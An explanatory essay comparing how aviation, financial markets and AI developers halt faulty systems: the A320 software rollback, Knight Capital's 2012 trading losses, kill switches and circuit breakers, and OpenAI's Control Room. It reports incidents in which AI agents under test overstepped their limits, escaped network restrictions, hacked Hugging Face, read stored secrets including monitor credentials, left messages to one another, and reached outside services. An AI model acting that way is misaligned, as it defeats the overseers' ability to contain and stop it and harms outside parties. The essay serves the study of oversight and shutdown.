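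*The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) describes how investigators narrowed down the cause of the dive. The weather was good, and the flight recorder showed that the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, had moved to produce the dive, so a gust had not caused it. The autopilot had been flying, which ruled out the pilots, and the sensors worked. That left the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the elevators and the surfaces that roll the aircraft. Engineers at Thales, the manufacturer, examined the computers and found no damage.

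An A320 has two of these computers, one in control and the other monitoring it. Wise writes that the second computer detected the fault within seconds and took over. BEA's early notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the dive happened during a switchover between the two. Either way, the backup limited the dive but did not prevent the injuries.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. A single particle can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Newser's *Cosmic Ray From Distant Star Suspected in Jet Emergency* reports that Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, found solar activity normal on the day of the emergency and suspects a cosmic ray from an exploding star instead.

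New software can be worse at catching the errors that particles cause, although it cannot attract more particles. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) gives the example of the Airbus A380's landing gear software, which Daniels helped to write. It kept three copies of every critical value, so if a particle changed one copy, the software could identify the error by comparing it with the other two. Daniels suspects that the latest ELAC software, L104, added a function without enough of this protection, but he calls this a guess. According to Wise, the NTSB had not published its final report by August 2026.

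Without first settling the cause, Airbus told airlines to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day, which took effect on 29 November. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced it, sets out the terms. Airlines had to change the software or the computer before an affected aircraft's next flight. They could first fly the aircraft to a place where mechanics could do the work, but only without passengers and in no more than three flights. After the change, they could not reinstall L104.

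About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. A320s without L104 kept flying, so the whole type was not grounded, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). In the United States the order applied to 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 might need the change, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The agency estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255. Ch-aviation reports that mechanics could load the old software between flights.

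The remaining aircraft needed new hardware. BBC's *Passengers face disruption as Airbus makes software updates to planes* reports that around 5,100 aircraft needed only software, which would leave about 900 older ones. The likely reason is that only some of the ELACs listed in the EASA directive accept new software through a data connection. Mechanics had to replace the whole unit if it did not.

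By 1 December, Airbus (2025) counted fewer than 100 aircraft that still needed the fix. Airlines had fixed over 98% of the fleet within three days of the alert. The early hardware estimate was probably too high, since Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update* (2025) reports that the expected impact shrank as airlines checked their aircraft.

Most of the delay came before the alert, while Airbus and the investigators spent 29 days tracing the dive to the software. Aircraft with L104 carried passengers throughout. Even an instant rollback would have shortened the 32 days between the dive and Airbus's count by only three.

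### What made the rollback possible

The earlier version was already certified and had flown on the same aircraft, so nobody had to write or test new software over a holiday weekend. EASA specified that airlines had to use L103+, and its directives of 2018 and 2022 further limited which ELACs they could install. Going back also removed whatever L104 had added. Daniels assumes that Airbus will develop a new version that restores those functions safely.

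Airlines also had to know which aircraft carried L104. The first alert did not list individual aircraft, so airlines had to search their own records, which identify the parts and software on each aircraft by part number. Airbus revised the alert twice by 29 November to clarify which configurations it covered. Industry sources told Daily Sabah that reporting delays left Airbus without a complete, current record of which version each aircraft used.

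The work was routine for the mechanics who did it. Airlines around the world already employed mechanics who were trained and legally authorized to change flight-control software and sign the aircraft off as fit to fly. If Airbus had needed to send its own engineers to every aircraft, the whole job could have taken months, even at three hours per aircraft.

The directives made the change compulsory, whereas an alert from Airbus alone would have left airlines some room to delay. The FAA normally invites public comment before it issues a rule, but it can skip that step when a danger is urgent. It did so here and sent its order straight to US owners on 28 November. The order bound each owner on receipt, more than five weeks before official publication made it binding on everyone else. The FAA has an agreement with EASA for sharing safety findings, and it adopted most of the European directive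 by reference instead of writing its own.

EASA returned to its ordinary process once the danger had passed. It published a draft of the replacement directive for comment in April 2026, and the final version took effect on 22 July. The final version kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install other approved versions besides L103+.

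## How do financial markets halt automated trading and restore service?

Airlines took three days to put the old software back on most of the A320 fleet, but a firm that trades shares by computer may have only seconds to stop a faulty program, which can place thousands of orders while its owners are still looking for the fault. Regulators therefore require automatic limits inside each firm, on each share and across the whole market. Restoring service is a separate problem, because banks and investors owe one another money that is due the same day even if the computers are down.

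### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

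Knight wrote new SMARS code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to start for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To switch on the new code, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which could now keep trading after it had filled an order.

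Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. Installing the code in stages gave little protection, probably because no orders with the flag arrived until the programme opened on 1 August.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

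Once the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading after filling each order because it had no counter to track what had been filled. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions as the market opened, so detection took little of the 45 minutes. But the trades were accumulating in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Their monitoring program raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its engineers looked for the bug while SMARS kept trading.

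One of Knight's attempted repairs made the fault worse. Knight rolled back the seven servers that were working correctly by removing the new code. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. The old version had been harmless for years only because no orders used the flag. To roll back safely, Knight would also have had to stop the flagged orders. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have stopped the orders without anyone needing to understand the bug.

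Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute of trading. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under its market access rule.

### Limits inside the firm

That rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), was already in force when Knight failed. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a plainly wrong price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must control the financial limits itself and review the whole system at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

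Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were accumulating, but the limit was not connected to the router. The firm ended up with unwanted positions worth $6.65 billion. If those positions grew at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the router in the first second.

Knight had missed this gap in its annual reviews. Compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After a trading error in 2011, the firm had made only the changes needed to prevent the same error from recurring.

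A limit is also of little use if staff can override it. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The trader overrode a pop-up warning, and no control would have rejected the whole order, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*.

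By the time the trader tried to cancel, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. That was less than 1% of what it had received, because it was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day. This slow pace gave the trader time to intervene, which Knight's engineers did not have. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

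The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, distinguishes two kinds of limit in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A soft block warns traders but lets them continue. A hard block stops the order, and traders must not be able to override it or avoid it by splitting the order. Firms must have hard blocks, while ESMA only recommends soft ones. Changing a hard block requires a review involving the risk and compliance departments, so a trader cannot raise the limit alone.

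### What a trading kill switch leaves behind

European law also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, and its version appears in *Resilience of Trading Systems*. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty program and leave the others running.

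ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a kill switch to be a mixture of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders at once. ESMA's 2026 briefing adds that a firm using another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. It also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they change the logic of its kill switch.

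The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a kill switch too. A venue must be able to cancel a firm's orders when the firm asks because it cannot delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. A firm whose own systems have frozen can therefore ask the venue to cancel its orders.

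A firm has to stop the program that produces the orders as well as cancel the orders still waiting. If Knight had only cancelled its waiting orders, SMARS would have sent more. Trades already made still stand after the program stops. When Knight stopped, it owned about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it wanted. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would have to obtain them. The rules on such sales require a firm to arrange to borrow the shares beforehand, which Knight had not done.

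Open positions like these keep gaining and losing money after the program has stopped. If the first group of stocks had fallen by 1% and the second had risen by 1%, Knight would have lost another $66.5 million without placing another order. Closing all the positions at once pushes prices against the firm, but waiting leaves it exposed to further price changes.

Stopping a trading program can create risk where there was little before. Suppose a program tries to profit from a small price difference by buying $10 million of a fund and then selling $10 million of the shares that the fund holds. If someone stops it between the two steps, the firm owns the fund with nothing to offset it, and a 2% fall in the fund's price costs the firm $200,000. A trading firm reaches a safe state only after someone has found the open positions, decided which to keep, and closed or offset the rest.

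The European regulation lets trading venues cancel or revoke transactions when the venues' own systems have malfunctioned. But the other side of each trade may already have relied on it, so a firm can't count on having its trades cancelled after its own mistake.

### Halting one share or the whole market

Exchanges apply their own limits in case a firm's controls fail or many firms sell at once. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors, describes the limits used in the United States. Each share has a price band, set at a fixed percentage above and below its average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share averaging $50, a 5% band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. No one may trade outside the band. If the price reaches the edge and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

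The bands catch sudden jumps better than slow errors. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, including 37 by more than 10%. A 10% rise spread evenly over 45 minutes is only about 1% every five minutes, and the band moves up with the price. A faulty program can therefore lose a great deal of money without the price reaching the edge of the band. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, from the LULD Plan, which runs the bands, found no need to recalibrate them.

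A fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, can trigger market-wide trading halts, often called circuit breakers. Exchanges calculate the thresholds for a halt each day from the index's previous close.

| Fall in the index | Level, if it closed at 6,000 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | At least 15 minutes' halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | At least 15 minutes' halt | No halt |
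| 20% | 4,800 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

Regulators have adjusted these thresholds several times. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) traces the first ones to 1988, after the crash of October 1987. They were fixed point drops in another index, the Dow Jones, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading. The first halt, in October 1997, came when the Dow had fallen by only 4.5%. The replacement thresholds proved too high in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market dropped 9% and recovered without reaching the new 10% threshold. The present levels date from 2012.

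The market first reached the 7% level in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and did so on four days that month. Each time, NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges and the regulators before the halt began and kept it open until all trading had resumed. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time. Some options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, briefly kept trading, and about 5,000 of those trades were later voided.

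NYSE concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but the SEC judged the evidence inconclusive and said only that they did not appear to do harm. Nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without a halt. In 1997, prices fell again after the first halt and soon triggered a second. Some economists suspect that traders rush to sell as prices approach a threshold because they fear being unable to sell once trading stops. The stronger argument for halts is that they give people time to check whether prices reflect real news or a fault.

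Exchanges restart trading with an auction. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), traders can submit and cancel certain orders during the halt, and the exchange then matches the waiting orders at a single price. On two of NYSE's sister exchanges, if the auction would produce a price outside set limits, the software widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. The 15-minute halt is therefore a minimum. In March 2020, every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and all other securities reopened within 30.

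Longer trading hours will leave less time for repairs. Five US exchanges plan to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. They will break from 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. each day for maintenance and other processing. An exchange that finds a fault on a Tuesday evening will have an hour to install and check a fix before trading resumes, unless it delays the opening.

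Overnight protection will also be looser. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows bands of at least 20% above and below the evening's reference prices, with no automatic pause when a price reaches the edge. The exchange where a share is listed can halt trading in it, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the night session. Fewer people trade at night, so an auction might not produce a reliable price.

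### The two-hour target

After two firms agree a trade, a clearing house guarantees it, and a settlement system later exchanges the shares for the money. If either stops, firms across the market may not receive what they are owed, and some of them need that money to pay others the same day.

For this reason, regulators require these institutions to plan to restart critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption. The institutions must also plan to complete settlement by the end of that day, even in extreme circumstances. Both requirements come from CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), a global standard written by committees of central banks and securities regulators.

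In the US, Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers the technology of exchanges, clearing houses and similar bodies. Their plans must aim to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption, and trading in general by the next business day. Critical systems include those for clearing and settlement, opening markets and halting trading. This order of priority makes sense because a bank that misses a large payment can bring down others, whereas investors who cannot trade for an afternoon are stuck with what they own.

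The planners who chose two hours were mainly thinking of physical disasters, such as a fire, a power cut or an attack on a building. Institutions prepare for these by running a second site far away and copying every transaction to it, so that it can take over quickly if the first site fails.

In 2016 the same committees applied the target to cyberattacks. Their guidance calls for "safe resumption of critical operations within two hours", according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers. Critics object that an attacker may alter the records instead of destroying them. The second site then copies the false entries within seconds, so switching to it does not recover the correct records.

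Suppose an attacker starts changing balances in a settlement system at 10:00 and staff discover this at 14:00. They have a clean copy from 09:55, but they must also rebuild four hours of genuine transactions and separate them from the false ones. At 50,000 transactions an hour, they have 200,000 to check. To meet the recovery target, they must have the system running by 16:00. The attacker may still have access to it. If they restart with wrong balances, the system will make wrong payments, which are hard to recover because settlement systems are designed to make payments final.

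The guidance partly addresses this objection: institutions must still build and test the ability to restart within two hours, but they should use judgement about when to do so. The National Law Review describes the trade-off as one between the importance of settling by the end of the day and the risk of spreading the attack. According to QA Financial, a trade publication, the guidance also acknowledges that some institutions may have to redesign their systems significantly to reach the target.

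This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves a hard decision to people who are under pressure to reopen and who may not discover corrupted records for days, though a missed deadline is obvious at once. The two-hour deadline is reasonable when a site has failed but its records are sound. If records have been corrupted, the end-of-day deadline matters more, and even that may have to be missed if nobody can tell which records are correct.

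### Tests and resilience rules

Regulation SCI requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their backup plans with selected member firms at least once a year, and to coordinate the tests across the industry. The tests include member firms because a backup site is useless if brokers cannot connect to it. The industry usually holds its main joint exercise on a Saturday, when a mistake cannot affect real trades. The exercise tests connections well but is less useful for testing how people make decisions in a crisis.

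Exchanges also rehearse market-wide halts together. When NYSE asked to make the current halt rules permanent, its first proposal did not require it to take part in tests. The SEC questioned this, and NYSE agreed to join every industry-wide test. Firms that take part must tell NYSE if they could not process the test messages. After any real halt, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months.

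Trading firms in the EU must test their algorithms before using them and after any material change. They also run stress tests, in which their systems must cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months, according to ESMA. British firms have similar duties, including a yearly self-assessment that senior managers must review, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

A test can cause the kind of loss it is meant to prevent. In October 2011, Knight used artificial data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. When the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks was still using that data to set the prices at which it offered to buy and sell shares. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, which made the return to normal operation part of the exercise.

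Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied one set of technology rules to banks, insurers, trading venues and most other financial firms. They must test the systems behind their critical functions every year, including a switch to backups and a simulated cyberattack. At least every three years, institutions that regulators select must also let hired attackers try to break into their live systems. Under DORA's detailed rules, clearing houses still have a two-hour limit, and trading venues should resume within or close to two hours. To deal with corrupted data, firms must restore backups on systems kept separate from the originals, and check and reconcile the records as they recover.

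Britain leaves more of the choice to firms. Each bank, insurer or exchange identifies its important services and sets an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption that customers or markets could bear. It then tests itself against severe but plausible scenarios. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances. A firm could set an easy limit, although its board must approve the choice and regulators can challenge it. Under FCA guidance, a firm should generally not rush to restore a service within its tolerance if that would increase the risk of harm to customers or the market.

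## How is a running AI model stopped, and how fast?

AI developers, like trading firms, can stop part of a service or all of it. In September 2023, when little public work existed on withdrawing a model after its release, O'Brien and colleagues proposed measures they called deployment corrections, which range from blocking a single user to destroying the model. OpenAI has since built a central switch for its research systems. Its incidents of July and September 2026 show what takes time when a company tries to stop a misbehaving model.

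### From one blocked user to full shutdown

Each measure acts on a different part of the serving system, and each lets some harm continue.

| Measure | What acts | Harm that can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Account checks at the developer's interface | Users whom nobody has identified do the same thing |
| Limits on request rates | Usage counters at the interface | Each permitted request can still be harmful |
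| Limits on capabilities | Safety classifiers, server settings or the weights | Harmful requests and outputs that the filters miss |
| Limits on uses | Customer checks, contracts and tool connections | Users hide what they are doing |
| Shutdown | Routing software, model servers or the power supply | Past actions and outside copies keep their effects |

A developer can restrict access to a model by blocking users who cause trouble or by admitting only those it has approved. An approved list lets it cut off the public while still supplying, say, an ambulance service. People who reach the model through another company's application are harder to block or approve individually, because the developer may see only that company's account.

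Limiting how many requests each account can make helps against harms that depend on volume. If a propaganda operation generates 600 messages an hour from one account and the developer caps every account at 20 an hour, the operation needs 30 accounts to maintain its output. The cap doesn't stop a user who needs only one dangerous answer.

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit, which makes agents practical for ordinary customers. Agents are programs in which a model pursues a task through many steps without waiting for a person. Some users direct agents to destabilise a small country's government, and agents are also used in a campaign to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking before it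 raises the limit again.

A developer can limit a model's capabilities by filtering its outputs, shortening the text it can process at once, stopping customers from training their own variants, or restricting how much it can do on its own. Most of these changes are quick because engineers can make them in the serving system. Training a dangerous ability out of the weights is slower and less certain to work. O'Brien and colleagues note that one common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

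A ban on certain uses, such as controlling vehicles, works only if the developer knows its customers well enough to catch those who ignore it. Cutting the model's connection to a tool is more reliable, because a model without access to a web browser cannot browse, whatever its user claims to be doing.

There are also degrees of shutdown. The developer can withdraw the model from the market, cut power to the machines that run it, delete it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve. The developer can restore a withdrawn model within minutes because its weights are intact. Cutting the power also stops anything else running on those machines. Deletion is permanent and would destroy evidence that investigators may need.

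Partial measures can fail together. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters on a different company's model faster than its engineers can repair them. Automatic rules remove the users they catch. The company under attack considers keeping its approved customers online but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts too, so it shuts the model down for everyone.

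O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for failures that develop quickly, and human triggers for dangers not covered by any preset threshold. Both kinds of trigger need a system to act on, which for OpenAI's research jobs is now Control Room.

### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping runaway AI within 35 seconds. According to the announcement, reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), it covers all inference in the company's research, including training, testing and data processing. Public products have their own takedown tools, so the 35-second limit does not describe how fast OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT. Anthropic provided the public test of that kind of shutdown in June, when it cut off Claude Fable 5.

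ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) follows a research job through the system:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a test of a new model. The job's code registers with Control Room and links itself to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identity number.
3. When the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request with this number to an inference engine, which runs the model on its chips.
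4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue. If it may, the engine produces the output.
5. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the job as stopped.
6. The job's code sends another request. The engine checks, finds that Control Room no longer permits the job, and refuses.

After a stop order, the job's code may keep running, but it receives no further output from any model. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that one job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs. A stop order therefore applies to the job on every engine it uses, without affecting other jobs. To withdraw a model from research altogether, staff would presumably have to stop every job that uses it, though a central register should make those jobs much easier to find.

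Control Room's check is in the few standard pieces of engine software that all research inference passes through. Unlike Knight Capital's unconnected trading limit, it therefore applies to every request, including those from badly written jobs. Researchers write the code for each job themselves, so if OpenAI had put the check there instead, a job with a bug might have skipped it.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks. OpenAI uses it to reduce the number of checks Control Room has to handle. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 jobs each make 100 requests a second, and each job spreads its requests over ten engines. Without a cache, Control Room would have to handle 100,000 checks a second. If each engine stores a job's permission for 35 seconds, Control Room has to handle fewer than 300. But an engine that received permission just before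 a stop order can keep serving the job until that permission expires.

OpenAI's 35-second limit runs from when Control Room receives a stop order until the job can make no further progress, according to the company's definition quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. In that time, an agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more, and a job with 1,000 such agents could issue 7,000. OpenAI could shorten the delay by sending stop orders straight to the engines instead of waiting for them to check for orders.

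The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that Control Room fails closed even if an attacker disables it, so an agent that crashed it would cut itself off. In November the arrangement covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

Faults in Control Room can halt researchers' work, so those under deadline may be tempted to bypass it. OpenAI continuously searches for models running outside the system. These searches matter as much as the switch, because Control Room cannot stop a job that was never registered with it.

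There is little evidence yet on how well this works in practice. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* found no published figures on how often OpenAI had used Control Room or how many jobs it had stopped by mistake, and no independent measurements of its speed. The two incidents before Control Room do show which delays it could have shortened.

### July 2026: eleven days before the alert

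In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past limits on their network access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public, did less. The tests ran without the safety classifiers that protect OpenAI's public products.

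OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring flags unusual network activity, and on-call staff advise that no stop is needed |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain access to the internet |
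| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | The main break-in ends |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring flags unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Staff finish blocking new runs of the test |
| 23 July | Staff have reported all jobs using the model's family shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the model and others derived from it |
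| 29 July | Staff find one more version from the family and shut it down |

Detection took eleven and a half days, counting from 8 July. Staff then needed another 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. The agents kept working in the meantime. They gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They might also have been able to interfere with a kill switch that relied on those machines or keys.

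Carrying out the decision then took about ten days. The version that staff found on 29 July was a saved copy that handled little traffic, which is probably why they had missed it.

If the count starts on 27 June, the 22 days until 19 July were mostly decision time, because monitoring had already raised an alarm and responders had traced the activity to the hacking test. The decision was probably harder because the agents had been instructed to hack, so signs of hacking could look like a test going to plan.

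OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access even earlier, in late May, along with agents leaving messages for one another. The leaders who handled the server failure on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. They arranged repairs for the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume two days later. The agents then got out by another route, so a stop in June might not have prevented the break-in unless someone had used the time to ask why the agents kept trying to get out. Salem's staff had made a similar mistake when they restarted the reactor with faulty breakers.

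Control Room alone would have done little about the break-in. If someone had used it as soon as the alert sounded on 19 July, it would have saved about five and a half hours out of nearly twelve days, or 2%. The agents had finished with Hugging Face six days before the alert. Control Room would have helped more with the search for remaining copies, because each job would already have been on a central list.

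An alarm on 8 July would have changed the outcome even if staff had been slow to decide what to do, because the agents regained the internet more than three days before they obtained any internal data from Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, but they did not cover these tests. The company calculates that its improved monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it used hindsight from this incident to improve their detection of such behaviour, so they may do less well on something new.

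### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI published its 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts on 18 August, after the July incident. The safety, security and research teams receive an urgent call at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the on-call staff let the test continue because they found no reason to stop it, whereas the new rule would have expected them to pause it unless they could justify continuing. The NRC made a similar change after Salem, requiring operators to trip the reactor before assessing the plant.

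The rule also lets responders end an experiment themselves. OpenAI said in August that it was still working out who could isolate systems, who could impose wider restrictions and who could approve a restart. It was also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the call, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

A monitor that stops jobs by itself can also stop harmless ones because of false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day, and two of them do something dangerous. Its monitor flags both, along with one in every thousand of the harmless jobs. If every alert stopped a job, the monitor would stop about twelve jobs a day, ten of them by mistake.

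That trade-off may be worthwhile for research, because a job stopped by mistake can usually restart from its last saved state, and losing a few hours of computing does far less harm than a break-in at another company. The same error rate would be much harder to accept on a public service, where each mistaken stop cuts off customers. Automatic stops therefore make the most sense inside the laboratory, which is also where developers run their least tested models.

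OpenAI tries to limit false alarms by screening in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated systems, which review the whole sequence of actions before anyone gets an alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, so a job that needs 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for monitoring.

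At first OpenAI required this monitoring only for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. In August it extended the requirement to all work in which its next model, Astra, used tools. The 30-minute rule offers no protection where monitors are absent, or where they rate a serious event as minor.

### 20 September 2026: a quick alert and a slow stop

About a month after OpenAI published the rule, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Its search tools found nothing useful, and it got past its network limits to reach a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot for the capital of France, then sent 18 more messages. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the chatbot first replied at 9:50, OpenAI's monitoring raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05, and the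 run ended at 12:34.

OpenAI had set up the system to stop such a run automatically. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this stop failed and the run continued until someone ended it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

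That confusion is understandable, because people who expect a machine to stop every dangerous run may assume that it has cleared any run still going. Salem's operators were similarly slow to realise that their automatic trip had failed. A screen reading "stop ordered, job still running" would have shown OpenAI's reviewers that the run had not been cleared.

Detection took 12 minutes, compared with eleven and a half days in July. The chronology doesn't give a time for the manual order, so the other 2 hours and 32 minutes cover both decision and execution. Nothing suggests that ending the run by hand was slow, so most of that time was probably spent deciding. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:32 unless they had shown that the alarm was false, but it continued for two more hours.

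The table sets the two incidents beside what could have happened in September.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, from 8 July | 11 days 12 hours | Up to 5 h 34 min | About 10 days to reach the last known copy |
| September | 12 min | Up to 2 h 32 min | Probably minutes, within the decision figure |
| September, with the 30-minute rule kept and Control Room in use | 12 min | Up to 30 min | Up to 35 sec |
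| September, with an automatic order to Control Room | 12 min | Almost none | Up to 35 sec |

A working automatic stop order would have ended the September run in under 13 minutes instead of 164. Control Room now accepts such orders. According to Diario TI, a monitoring model watches every job in which OpenAI trains a frontier model by trial and error, and the monitoring system can send the stop order itself when it finds a severe problem. OpenAI's announcement cites the September case as one its monitor detected, but does not explicitly present Control Room as the fix for the automatic stop that failed.

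According to Infobae's commentary, legislators prompted by such incidents were demanding an off switch that already existed, and the slow part was deciding to press it. That is largely right, but the decision was slow partly because the automatic stop had failed, so better equipment and clearer instructions would both have helped.

The quick alert on 20 September was also better than OpenAI's usual performance. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a later review found other agents that had reached outside services, and that monitoring had underrated the severity of some cases. Some alerts had described an attempt as a failure because the agent did not get the information it sought, even though its messages had left the closed environment. In a separate case, an agent entered part of an Australian government health portal without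 permission on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing old activity on 11 August, a delay of 54 days to which a 35-second switch makes no practical difference.

After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the incident.

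### Stopping a model without its help

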